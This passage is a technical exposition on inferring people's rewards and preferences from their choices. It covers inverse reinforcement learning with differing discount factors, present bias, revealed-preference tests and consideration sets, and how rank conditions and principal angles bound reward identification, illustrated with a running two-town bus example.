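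The row with no solution may be the most relevant to practice, because economists rarely estimate the discount factor. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, most studies fix it somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99. An analyst who gives Ana and Ben the same conventional number assumes away the only difference between them, so no common reward can explain both of them. The analyst would then naturally, but wrongly, conclude that they want different things.

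### Three people with unknown patience

A third person can expose some of these mistakes. Let Cleo have the same reliable bus and a discount factor of 0.2, so that her log-odds of leaving town 1 are 0.2. If an analyst has Ana and Cleo right but puts Ben at 0.6, the three points do not lie on a line, and no shared reward fits. But the analyst could also put Cleo, Ana and Ben at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Those points lie on a line with a slope of 3, so the false reward from before fits all three neighbours. With two towns, this kind of error can go undetected for any number of people, because the analyst can always shrink the gaps between the true factors by the same proportion.

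In environments with more states, people of different patience can differ in the whole pattern of values they assign across states, and adjusting one discount factor per person usually can't account for those differences. Each additional person adds |A| × |S| equations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, but only |S| values and one discount factor to solve for.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. Their simulated experts share a reward and an environment but have different discount factors, which the analyst does not know. The reward depends only on the state the expert reaches, which excludes many false rewards, including the one above with travelling bonuses. For any set of assumed discount factors, a rank calculation shows whether some reward reproduces all the experts' policies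 and whether that reward is unique. A unique reward can still be false, as in the example of Ana and Ben.

They ran the calculation in three small simulated domains. In the "toy" domain, an expert can go straight for a final state worth 10, which works with probability 0.95, or first try for one of two intermediate states that lead on to it. One intermediate state is worth 6 and can be reached with probability 0.9, and the other is worth 7 and can be reached with probability 0.6. A failed attempt uses up a step. More patient experts are more willing to take the detour. In the second domain, experts choose between a small reward nearby and a large one further off, and in the third they can risk walking along a cliff.

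Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors for three soft-optimal experts, using values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, about a million combinations in all. In each domain, only the true combination admitted any reward that reproduced the three policies. So the experts' patience did not have to be known in advance, because both it and the reward could be identified from their behaviour.

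With two experts in the toy domain, by contrast, every pair of distinct discount factors on the grid was compatible with exactly one reward, up to a constant. Yao and colleagues then tested these candidate rewards in 100 new environments with random dynamics and discount factors. They computed the best policy for each candidate and measured how much of the attainable true reward it lost. For about 40% of the candidates, the policy lost more than half on average, even though every candidate fitted the original two experts perfectly.

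The success with three experts depends on knowing their policies exactly. A real record gives only approximate policies, so an analyst has to accept approximate fits, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this enlarges the set of acceptable answers. Results from their own estimation method, which tolerates small mismatches, show by how much. In the toy domain, the method put the factors in the right order but estimated them as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98, when the true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. The reward it learned lost 21% of the attainable value in new environments. The losses in the other two domains were 4% and essentially zero.

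Experts who always take the best action reveal even less about their patience. In the toy domain, going straight for the final state is best for every discount factor up to about 0.43, so an expert who does this could have any factor in that range. The randomness in soft-optimal choice lets small differences in patience show up in behaviour.

### Finding patience in things that matter only later

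Economists have mostly tried to infer a person's patience from changes in that person's circumstances. Suppose the bus company announces each morning whether that day's bus is certain to run or has only an even chance. The walk to the stop and the immediate reward for setting out are the same either way, but the chance of waking up in the other town differs. Someone who didn't care about the future would ignore the announcement. For a given preference between the towns, the more a person cares about tomorrow, the more the announcement should affect the decision to travel.

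An *exclusion restriction* assumes that something affects the future but not the current reward. In 2020, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord turned this idea into a theorem, which *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* restates and extends. Once the analyst has chosen an anchor, exactly one reward fits the data for each candidate discount factor. The analyst computes that reward and compares its values for an action in two situations where they are assumed to be equal. If they differ, the candidate is wrong. A follow-up by Abbring and co-authors showed that the number of candidates that survive one such test is at most the number of states. Further restrictions can narrow them down to one.

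The method needs only one person, but it needs some knowledge of the reward to learn that person's patience. If the notice also makes the wait at the stop more stressful, the restriction is false. The anchor is also an assumption about the reward, and the anchor that set the value of staying to zero gave the wrong reward for Ana. A false anchor can distort the estimated discount factor too.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* shows that the analyst can sometimes replace the anchor with restrictions from economic theory, such as that profit rises with demand or that a cost doubles when all input prices double. If the restriction is an equation, the true discount factor must be a root of a polynomial that the analyst can compute from the data. An inequality, such as a payoff never falling as some variable rises, gives a range for the discount factor instead.

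In one numerical example, a firm decides each period whether to operate in a market. Its entry cost, its fixed cost and the scrap value it receives on leaving do not depend on demand, and the analyst knows how operating profit depends on demand. These facts are enough to recover the true discount factor of 0.95, but not to separate the two costs and the scrap value. In another simulated entry model, which unlike the first had an anchor, inequalities alone confined the factor to between 0.939 and 0.972.

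Recovering patience without the reward suits a comparison between people, because the comparison requires each person's discount factor as an input and can supply the missing parts of the reward where the rank condition holds. Any mistake in the restrictions would still carry over to the comparison, but the restrictions can be much weaker than a full description of what people want.

Estimates from real data are less precise. The same paper applies the method to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. It sorts fields into types by how their farmers rotate crops, and lets each type have its own payoff function and discount factor. One type plants corn after corn about 40% of the time. If the payoff from a crop rises with its market profitability, the discount factor for this type lies between 0.681 and 0.848. The whole range is below the values economists usually assume,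 though other studies that estimate the factor also often find low values. The range is also wide, which matters because lowering the assumed factor from 0.8 to 0.6 tripled the gap between the towns in the example of Ana and Ben.

### Present bias

In Richard Thaler's example from 1981, people who prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. A single discount factor can't explain this reversal, because it treats a one-day delay the same way whenever it occurs. Economists often describe the pattern with two numbers. A standard discount factor δ applies to every step of delay, and a *present-bias factor* β applies once to everything that isn't immediate. With β = 0.4 and δ close to 1, two apples tomorrow are worth about 0.8 of an apple today, so the person takes the one apple now. When both options are at least a year away,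 β reduces them equally, so the person prefers the two apples.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, asked whether exclusion restrictions can reveal both β and δ. Their model assumes an anchor and a *sophisticated* person, who correctly foresees their own future bias. The simplest case has three periods. The last period has no future, so choices there reveal current payoffs relative to the anchor, and the analyst can use these to calculate how much each final state is worth. In the middle period, the analyst compares two states in which an action has the same immediate payoff but different prospects. If the prospects differ by 2 and the person's log-odds differ by 1, the person weights the next period by 0.5, which is the product βδ. More comparisons in the middle period only measure this product again.

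To separate the two factors, the analyst needs a similar comparison in the first period, when the person is looking two steps ahead. The person then gives the middle period weight βδ and the last period weight βδ². The first-period self also takes into account that the middle-period self will give too little weight to the last period. With three periods, two suitable restrictions determine both factors. In longer problems, several pairs of factors may fit, but their number is finite unless the two restrictions overlap in a particular algebraic way.

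Abbring and colleagues conclude that realistic amounts of data allow precise estimates of the product of β and δ but only poor estimates of each factor, because the two enter the equations in nearly interchangeable ways. In the two-town example, they can't be separated at all. Ana can reach both towns every morning, so today's decision affects only tomorrow's reward, and she would behave exactly the same with β = 0.625 and δ = 0.8 as with a single factor of 0.5. The difference would matter if a choice affected rewards two or more days away.

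Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for behaviour specific to present bias. A present-biased person who expects to overspend may pay to lock their savings away, while someone who is merely impatient has no reason to. They knew of no formal result that used this willingness to restrict one's own future options to identify such models.

### Other ways of discounting the future

Psychologists often describe human discounting with a hyperbola, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), with k > 0. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, examined what an analyst can learn from the behaviour of people who discount this way or any other. Only exponential discounting, which applies the same factor at every step, guarantees that the plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow.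 With any other kind, the person's preferred plan can change over time, so the analyst also has to assume how the person deals with those changes.

Their example is a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership and never uses it. A *sophisticated* person predicts this and doesn't buy. All three have the same reward and the same discounting, so an analyst who attributed their different behavior to differences in patience would be mistaken.

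Skalse and Abate prove that, for soft-optimal versions of the naïve and sophisticated types, one person's behaviour leaves the usual ambiguity of one free number per state. The rewards that fit are related by a modified form of potential shaping, which has no simple formula. They also show that a reward learned from someone who discounts in one way does not, in general, predict what a person with the same reward would do if they discounted in another. This result holds in nearly all environments where every episode ends after a limited number of steps, provided the two kinds of discounting give the next step a different weight relative to the present. For every true reward, there is then another that predicts the same behaviour for the person observed but different behaviour for someone who discounts the other way. An adviser who watched a hyperbolic discounter in one environment could not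 work out what that person should do if they discounted consistently.

This is a problem for inference from one person's record, but it also means that the second person's behaviour would rule out some rewards that the first person's allows, and a comparison relies on that. Skalse and Abate do not show that the second person's behaviour would rule out all the false rewards. The rank condition settles that question for exponential discounting, but their paper contains no equivalent for hyperbolic discounting.

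### Foresight that depends on the situation

People may also look further ahead in some situations than in others. If Ana thought less about tomorrow when in town 2, she would leave more often, and an observer who assumed constant patience would probably conclude that she liked the ride home. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, try to allow for this. They model each participant as having one reward and a mixture of policies that changes with the situation. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps. The reward is the same for all of a participant's policies, but it may differ between participants.

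They fitted the model to two simulated road tasks, in which 52 people crossed streets as pedestrians and 47 people overtook cars on a highway. On held-out episodes, the action the model rated most likely matched the participant's action 64.7% of the time in the pedestrian task and 71.8% in the highway task. The standard method, which assumes planning without a fixed limit, matched 54.9% and 62.9%. A version with the same set of policies but a fixed mixture within each episode matched 61.7% and 67.5%. Varying the depth from moment to moment therefore accounts for some of the improvement over the standard method, but less than half in both tasks.

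Better prediction is weak evidence that the model has found the right reward. A method that imitated the participants without learning a reward predicted even better, with 68.9% and 79.4%. Depth is also hard to interpret, because each policy counts a fixed number of steps explicitly and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. Kim and colleagues note that if the estimate were exact, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth. On the highway task, their measure of how depth shifts near another vehicle was only weakly reproducible across training runs. They do not treat the learned reward as identified and do not transfer it to environments with different dynamics.

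Changing one person's foresight could in principle help identify a reward, because that person's choices would then provide the kind of contrast that Ana and Ben provide together. But the model infers planning depth and reward from the same choices, so a wrong estimate of one can be offset by a wrong estimate of the other, as happened when the analyst put Ben's discount factor at 0.6. Kim and colleagues propose testing their measure by manipulating foresight, for instance by putting participants under time pressure, which earlier experiments found makes people plan less far ahead. The experimenter would then know from the design which choices involved shorter planning, but would have to assume that time pressure does not change what people want.

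## What do different choice sets, prices and budgets reveal?

People also differ in what they can afford and which options they have. Economists first studied these differences in one-off purchases, which require no planning ahead. An observer of such purchases doesn't have to separate an action's immediate appeal from the appeal of what it leads to, so it is easier to see what differences in prices and budgets reveal.

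### Two shopping baskets

Ana shops where a loaf of bread costs 1 and a cheese costs 2. She spends 10 and takes home 4 loaves and 3 cheeses. Ben shops where a loaf costs 2 and a cheese costs 1. He also spends 10 and takes home 3 loaves and 4 cheeses. We assume for now that both always buy the best basket they can afford.

Economists call a basket *revealed preferred* to another if someone bought it when the other would have cost no more. Ben's basket would have cost Ana 11, which was over her budget, so her purchase doesn't show which of the two she likes better. Ana's basket would also have cost Ben 11. Based on these purchases, Ana and Ben could have the same preferences.

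Cleo pays 1 for a loaf or a cheese and has 7 to spend, so she could buy anything from no loaves to seven. If she has the same preferences as Ana and Ben and spends all her money, she will buy between 3 and 4 loaves. Suppose she bought 5 loaves and 2 cheeses instead. She could have afforded Ana's basket, so she must like her own at least as much. But Cleo's basket would have cost Ana only 9, leaving Ana money to add something to it, so Ana must like her own basket better. Both can't be true if the two women have the same preferences. The same argument rules out any purchase of more than 4 loaves, and a comparison with Ben rules out fewer than 3. Comparing people who face different prices therefore narrows the possibilities, as comparing people with different buses did.

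The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. If basket x is revealed preferred to basket y, directly or through a chain of other baskets, then whoever bought y must not have been able to get x for less money. Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967, which Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, set out in its modern form, makes this rule a complete test. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function (the counterpart of a reward for one-off purchases) explains all of them. This is also equivalent to finding a worth U for each basket and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases t and s,

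U_t − U_s ≤ λ_s × (cost of basket t at the prices of purchase s − cost of basket s at those prices)

Here λ_s is the value of an extra unit of money to the buyer, not a temperature. The inequality means that basket t can be better than basket s by at most the value of the extra money t would have cost. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can check them quickly. Ana's basket would have cost Ben 1 more than his own, and Ben's would have cost Ana 1 more than hers, so both inequalities hold if the two baskets have equal worth.

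Suppose Ana instead buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses, and Ben buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. Each still spends 10 but could have bought the other's basket for 8. The inequalities become U_B − U_A ≤ −2λ_A and U_A − U_B ≤ −2λ_B. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_A + λ_B), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no single utility function can explain both purchases.

If one person had made both purchases, we would conclude that their tastes had changed or that they had made a mistake. When we pool purchases by different people as if one person had made them, the same failure could also mean that the people want different things. Crawford and De Rock therefore describe the pooled test as a check for common preferences. They report that John Gross ran it in 1995 on American households surveyed in 1976 and concluded that the households did not share a utility function. A single household with unusual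 tastes is enough to make the whole sample fail, so this result does not show how widely tastes differed.

### How many kinds of shopper are there?

In *How many types are there?* (2013), Crawford and Pendakur looked for the smallest number of utility functions needed to explain a population's purchases. To do this, they divided households into as few groups as possible such that the purchases within each group satisfy GARP. Their data covered 500 Danish households' total purchases of six kinds of milk over a month. There are too many possible groupings to try them all, so they designed an algorithm that puts upper and lower bounds on the minimum. They found that four or five types were enough to explain every household's choices.

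*What Types are There?* (Cosaert, 2019) represents each household as a dot and joins two dots if each household could have afforded the other's basket but didn't buy it. If we consider only clashes between pairs, the smallest number of types is the smallest number of colours needed so that no two joined dots match.

Most of the milk buyers fit into the first few types. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, reanalysed the approximate counts. One utility function leaves 179 of the 500 households unexplained, and two leave 79. Liang's figures imply that three leave 26, four leave 8 and five leave none. Liang argues that the last two types are better understood as errors than as tastes, because accepting all five means believing that at most 1.6% of the choices were mistakes. With an error rate of about 5%, Liang's method finds three types.

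Three to five types is the minimum needed for the 500 households, and the number can be small simply because the data are weak. It may therefore support the shared-reward assumption less than it seems to. The same applies to the view of economists such as George Stigler and Gary Becker, who wanted to explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes instead of tastes. Each household appears only once, so it can't contradict itself, and it can contradict another household only if their budgets overlap in the right way. Ana and Ben's first pair of baskets would put them in the same type even if Ana loved bread and Ben hated it.

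Castillo and Freer show how large this effect can be in *Revealed Differences*. They used an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch participants each divided 25 budgets between two risky assets. They counted two people as different if their pooled choices were further from consistent than either person's own choices. By this measure, the participants formed 131 types. They then applied Crawford and Pendakur's method to the same choices, treating each of the 29,550 budgets as if it came from a separate person, and found only 11 types. The two methods also treat inconsistent choices differently, so only part of the gap comes from discarding who made each choice. Still, a population with many different preferences can evidently look quite uniform when the observer sees only one choice from each person.

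Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, therefore estimates the smallest and largest differences between two people's preferences that are consistent with their choices. Surana measures the difference as the share of pairs of baskets that the two people rank in opposite orders. For Ana and Ben's first pair of baskets, neither purchase shows a ranking, so the measure could be 0 or 1. After the second pair of purchases, it must be 1. Surana used these bounds to group American households with similar preferences, and the groups predicted purchases considerably better than groups based on observed characteristics.

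An observer who knows the number of types may still not know what each type wants. Liang proves that if the observer doesn't know which preference produced which choice, then whenever a set of three or more preference rankings fits the choices, another set of the same size also fits. If the observer sees only the population's total choices, the types' separate behaviour is hidden too. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2026) shows that an analyst with some qualitative knowledge of how each type chooses can recover this behaviour if and only if the types differ enough from one another.

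### Taking options away from someone who plans ahead

In the two-town example, where people plan ahead, a difference in options adds much less information about the reward than a difference in buses. Suppose Ben has the same reward, discount factor and reliable bus as Ana, but no bus leaves town 2, so he has to stay once he arrives. Every reward in the family that fits Ana's behaviour then gives him a 0.550 probability of leaving town 1, whatever the gap t in long-run value between the towns, so watching Ben tells us nothing about t. His probability is lower than Ana's 0.622 because the soft-optimal model places value on having several options, and Ben has only one in town 2.

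This happens in every environment. The rewards in Ana's family differ by potential shaping, which adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] to the reward. Suppose V(s), the long-run value of each state, rises by Φ(s) as a result. The long-run value of an action becomes

r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] + γE[V(s') + Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

Every option in the state has gained the same amount, Φ(s), so V(s) has also risen by Φ(s), as we supposed. This is true whichever options are available, and the shared gain cancels when the person compares them. Removing any set of options therefore cannot rule out any of the false rewards that shaping produces, as long as the remaining options lead to the same places and the discount factor stays the same.

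Removing an option can lose information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general theorem allows for shaping and also leaves the reward unrestricted in situations that never occur. Ben never takes a bus out of town 2, so his record alone would be compatible with any reward for taking one.

A fare works in the same way if we treat it as a deduction from the reward for travelling. Comparing Ana, who travels free, with Ben, who pays, would show how much Ben minds paying, but not whether they travel for the ride or for the town. If we instead include Ben's money in the state, the fare affects how much he has tomorrow. This is a difference in dynamics, so the comparison might identify the reward. We could check whether it does with the rank condition from the comparison of buses.

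Every reward in Ana's family predicts the same behaviour after an option disappears, so an analyst can predict the effect of removing an option without knowing which reward is correct. Economists sometimes want such predictions. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) cites a study by Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin, who modelled women's decisions about work, children and welfare and then simulated abolishing a welfare programme. Such a prediction still requires a correct model of the noise in people's choices and of where the remaining options lead. If abolishing the programme also changed wages, the prediction would depend on which reward the analyst chose.

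### What a missing option shows about the others

Removing options is more informative if the person always takes the best one. Suppose Ana can leave town 1 by bus or taxi and takes the bus every morning. The observer learns that she ranks the bus first, but not whether she prefers the taxi to staying at home. One morning the bus drivers strike and she takes the taxi, which shows that she prefers it to staying. The observer can work out her whole ranking by removing the best remaining option each time.

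The ranking reflects long-run values, so it combines the appeal of the ride with the appeal of the destination, except when two options lead to the same place. The bus and the taxi both take Ana to town 2, so her preference for the bus must come from the immediate reward. If Ana knows the strike will last one morning, her future is the same as before and the ranking applies to her ordinary life. If the bus is gone for good, the observer learns how she ranks taking the taxi against staying when there are no buses in her future, and that ranking could be different.

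If Ana is soft-optimal, a one-day bus strike reveals nothing new about her reward. Say she normally takes the bus on 50% of mornings, takes a taxi on 30% and stays home on 20%. During the strike she will take the taxi with probability 0.6 and stay home with probability 0.4. The observer could already see this 3 to 2 ratio, which shows how much better the taxi is for her than staying home. If the ratio changed during the strike, the observer would know that the model was wrong. It could change, since people who give up the bus may well favor the taxi over staying home by more than 3 to 2. Banzhaf (2026) reports in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* that critics fault models with such random errors for unrealistic substitution patterns and for putting unreasonably high values on new options. Banzhaf's alternative starts from revealed preference.

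If someone always takes the best option, an experimenter can learn how much better it is only by changing the dynamics, meaning what the options lead to, and not just by removing options. In an example from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experimenter moves two rewarding places, x and y, nearer or further away. The person goes to y once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which limits how much better x can be. An experimenter who can redesign the environment freely needs few experiments to find the reward to within a permitted error, because halving that error takes only a fixed number of extra ones.

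### A bus that never leaves

Suppose the company closes Ben's bus line in both towns, so he can no longer travel between them. We could model this by removing travel from his options. Or we could say that he can still go to the stop, pay and wait, but the bus never leaves, so he always wakes up where he was.

If Ben cannot choose to travel, comparing him with Ana reveals nothing about t, for the reason given above. If he can choose to travel but never arrives, the comparison reveals everything except the usual constant. Because setting out has no effect on where he ends up, his log-odds of doing so from town 1 equal the immediate bonus for travelling, 0.5 − t/2, as with Ana's cancelled bus. Ben sets out on half of all mornings, so his log-odds are 0, the bonus is 0 and t is 1, its true value. This is the extreme case of the earlier unreliable bus, with the chance of arriving reduced from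 one half to zero.

Whether a constraint helps to identify the reward can depend on how the analyst models it, and the wrong model can badly distort the estimate. Suppose Ben has no way of leaving town 1, but the analyst assumes he could set out and wait for a bus that never comes. The record shows Ben staying in town 1 every day. The analyst, allowing for a short record, puts his chance of setting out at 1%. That makes the bonus for travelling −4.6, so t is 10.2, and the analyst concludes that a day in town 2 is worth about 5.6 more than a day in town 1, when the true difference is 1. The analyst has wrongly explained Ben's staying by a strong dislike of travelling, and then has to assume an equally strong preference for town 2 to explain why Ana travels.

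The ineffective option has to be the same action for both people. If Ana also enjoys the view from the window, which Ben doesn't get in a parked bus, their immediate rewards for "travelling" differ. Ben must also know that the bus won't leave. If he goes to the stop hoping it will, his choices reflect what he expects as well as what he wants.

Real people may also choose useless options too rarely for this to work. If paying the fare lowers Ben's reward by 2 units, he will pay it on 12% of mornings. If it lowers his reward by 5, he will pay on fewer than 1%, and the observer will need a very long record to tell 5 from 6. Someone who always takes the best option would never pay, so the observer would learn only that paying isn't pleasant.

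Many constraints fall between the two cases. Someone who lives where there are no vacancies can't take a job but can still send applications. The applications show what applying is worth to that person, but a job is still not an option.

### Options that people never considered

So far the analyst has known which options Ben had, even if they modelled one of them wrongly. A record of choices often doesn't include this. Ben may never take the train because he dislikes it, because it doesn't stop near him or because he has never heard of it. Economists call the options a person actually compares the *consideration set*. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, contrasts two extremes. People's choices reveal their preferences if they compare every option, but if each person has only one option in mind, their choices show only which option it was.

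Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot infers a person's reward while assuming the wrong choice set. They found that the mistake sometimes does no harm on average and is sometimes very harmful. In the example of the two towns, a robot that wrongly believes Ben could have taken a taxi will conclude from his bus trips that he prefers the bus. This does no harm if he does prefer it, but if he would rather take a taxi, the robot will keep putting him on the bus after taxis arrive. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for implausible combinations of choice and choice set and check them with the person. They mostly drew the choice sets in their tests at random, whereas the options real people lack are likely to follow a pattern. For example, poorer people lack the expensive ones.

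One response is to assume very little about the sets and accept a less precise answer. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only a minimum size for each person's set. If there are five ways to get to work and everyone considers at least four, then each person's pick must be their first or second choice, because they overlooked at most one option. So if 30% of people cycle, at least 30% rank cycling first or second. This holds even if the people who overlook the train are those who would have liked it most. However, the analyst gets only a range of possible preferences, and the range widens quickly as the minimum size falls. If everyone considers at least two of the five options, all we learn from someone's choice is that it isn't their least favourite.

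Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, get a more precise answer from how choices respond to prices. Suppose 80% of customers are with their old insurer and 20% are with a rival. If everyone compared the two, only the difference in price would matter, so raising the old insurer's price by 10 would move as many customers to the rival as cutting the rival's price by 10. Now suppose the rival's share rises to 25% after the price increase but only to 21% after the cut. A natural explanation is that customers don't look at the rival until their own bill goes up.

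The difference between the two responses measures the change in attention. The rival's share equals the share of customers who look at it multiplied by the share of those who then choose it. The rival's price cut affects only the second number, multiplying it by 21/20. The old insurer's price rise has the same effect on the second number, but the rival's share grows by 25/20 in total, so the share of customers who look must have grown by a factor of 25/21, or about 19%. To find out how large that share is, the analyst also needs a case where it is already known, such as a price so high that everyone shops around.

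An earlier version of the paper, by Abaluck and Adams (2017), reports a laboratory experiment in which they recovered both preferences and the probability of considering each item from people's final choices alone. They also applied the model to hotel bookings on Expedia and to Medicare drug insurance. The laboratory result is the stronger evidence, because an experimenter can control which items people see and check the estimates against that record. In the insurance data, the asymmetry could in principle have another cause, such as customers resenting a price rise more than they welcome an equal discount.

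The method also depends on attention responding to prices or other characteristics. If Ben would overlook the train whatever it cost, there would be no asymmetry to measure. *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (2024) compares models in which people overlook options for reasons unrelated to how good the options are with a standard model in which everyone considers everything. The models make the same range of predictions about changes in how attractive the options are, within limits on how much the options differ, but not about changes in what people notice. An analyst could therefore predict how Ben's neighbourhood would respond to a cheaper train without knowing whether people dislike the train or have never thought of it, but would need to know this to predict the effect of delivering a timetable to every home.

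## How much variation is enough for a useful answer?

The rank condition is either met or not met; it doesn't measure how much two people's circumstances differ. Ben's bus originally ran half the time, which was enough to meet it. Suppose the bus now runs on 99% of mornings. The rank is still 3, so Ana's and Ben's exact policies still determine their reward, but nobody has exact policies.

### A bus that runs 99% of the time

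With the better bus, Ben leaves town 1 with probability 0.6219 and Ana with probability 0.6225. If Ben had a reward from Ana's family, his log-odds of leaving town 1 would be 0.5 − t/398, where t is Ana's gap in long-run value between the towns under that reward. They were 0.5 − t/6 when his bus ran half the time. The observer therefore recovers t by multiplying the difference between Ana's and Ben's log-odds by 398 instead of 6, which multiplies any error in that difference by the same factor.

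Small errors are now enough to make the answer badly wrong. The true value is t = 1, but if Ben happens to leave on 62.4% of the mornings in the record, the observer gets t = −2.6 and concludes that town 2 is the worse place to stay. If he leaves on 62.0% of them, the observer gets t = 4.2.

| | Bus runs half the time | Bus runs 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 3 | 3 |
| Smallest non-zero singular value | 0.129 | 0.0022 |
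| Error in t if Ben's log-odds are off by 0.01 | 0.06 | 4 |
| Mornings needed for a standard error of 0.5 in t | about 590 | about 2.7 million |

The last row gives the number of mornings on which Ben wakes up in town 1, under the generous assumption that the observer knows Ana's policy and both bus services exactly. At one a day, 2.7 million mornings is more than 7,000 years.

The *singular values* in the table measure this fragility for a system of any size. Multiplying a list of candidate state values, scaled to length 1, by the matrix of the linear system gives the change in log choice probabilities that those values would produce. The usual constant produces no change, so one singular value is always zero. The smallest non-zero singular value is the length of the smallest change that the remaining directions can produce. If it is tiny, a large change in the values barely affects behaviour,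 so a small error in measured behaviour can cause a large error in the values. In the worst case, the error is magnified by one divided by this singular value. That factor is about 8 for the original bus and about 450 for the better one.

### When the dynamics are estimates too

The observer also has to estimate how often the buses run. If Ben's bus runs 99% of the time but the observer puts it at 98%, the estimate of t falls from 1 to 0.5. If the observer puts it at 99.5%, the estimate rises to 2.

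Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which an analyst can trust a rank test done on estimated dynamics. Let ε be a bound on the error in each estimated table of next-state probabilities, measured by the most it can stretch a list of length 1. Let σ be the second-smallest singular value of the matrix built from the estimates. (Their theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but the proof uses the singular value.) The true environments pass the rank test if

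σ > ε × √(2|A|) × max(γ_A, γ_B)

where |A| is the number of actions. For Ana and Ben, the factor after ε is √4 × 0.5 = 1, so the condition is simply σ > ε. An error in the reliability of Ben's bus counts double in ε. The observer therefore has to know the reliability to within about 6 percentage points for the original bus, and to within about 0.1 points for the better one.

The condition is cautious. Any reliability below 100% passes the rank test here, so an estimate of 99% with an error of just under one point would also have been safe. But the smaller σ does increase the amount of data needed. Rolland and colleagues show that the error in the estimated dynamics shrinks with the square root of the number of observed transitions, so meeting the condition for the better bus takes over 3,000 times as many observations. Meeting the condition guarantees only that exact data would give a unique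 answer. The observer who estimated the bus's reliability at 98% got a unique answer that was wrong by half.

### The angle between two environments

Singular values describe errors in the solution of the equations, but an observer usually wants to know how badly the recovered reward will perform in a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) answer this question with a geometric measure in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

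Every possible reward can be represented as a point in space. The rewards that fit Ana's behaviour form a flat surface through the true reward, and those that fit Ben's form another. Both surfaces contain the direction that adds a constant, so we set it aside. In the two-town example, this leaves a line for each person, and the lines cross at the true reward. The angle between them is the *second principal angle* between the environments (the first is always zero because of the shared constant). With more states, it is the smallest angle between the two surfaces after we set the constant aside. It is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. For Ana and Ben, it is 8.1 degrees with the original bus and 0.12 degrees with the better one.

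With a finite record, the observer knows only that the reward lies close to each line, so each line widens into a band. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small diamond. If they are nearly parallel, the diamond is long and thin, and a reward far from the truth can lie inside both. Its farthest tip is at a distance of half the band's width divided by sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle. The loss from acting on a wrong reward grows at most with the square of its distance from the true one, which gives the theorem:

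loss in any new environment ≤ misfit / (c × sin²(θ/2))

The *misfit* is how far from optimal the observed people would be if the recovered reward were theirs. The constant c depends on the noise in their choices and the range of possible rewards. For the same c, getting the same guarantee with the better bus requires a misfit about 5,000 times smaller than with the original bus.

The constant can be very large. For soft-optimal people, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, rewards go up to 1 and the temperature is 1, that factor alone is e^20, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting an actual loss.

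Their own example shows that the danger is still real. It has two states, worth 1 and 0 a day. In the first environment, the person's actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, they have almost no effect, but the rank condition holds. Someone who can't influence anything has no reason to favour either action, so both people choose nearly at random. A reward with the wrong sign, which treats the good state as the bad one, fits the first person's behaviour perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a person who follows this reward loses on average about 4.81 of long-run value, on a scale where staying in the good state forever is worth 10.

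In simulations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recovered a reward from two people crossing a windy grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. They varied the wind's strength, meaning the chance that it pushed the person an extra cell, from 1% to 100%, and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. Stronger winds widened the angle between the environments and brought the recovered reward closer to the true one. The recovered reward also worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped directions.

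Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single person transfers, with a small error, to environments close enough to that person's own. In Ana's family of rewards, for example, predictions of Ben's chance of leaving town 1 differ by less than 0.2 percentage points between t = 0 and t = 3 when his bus runs 99% of the time. An observer who only wants to predict this Ben can use either reward with little error. The choice matters when the company cancels the bus, but comparing Ana with this Ben barely helps an observer choose. How much variation is enough therefore depends on how much the new situation differs from those already observed.

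### Competing airlines

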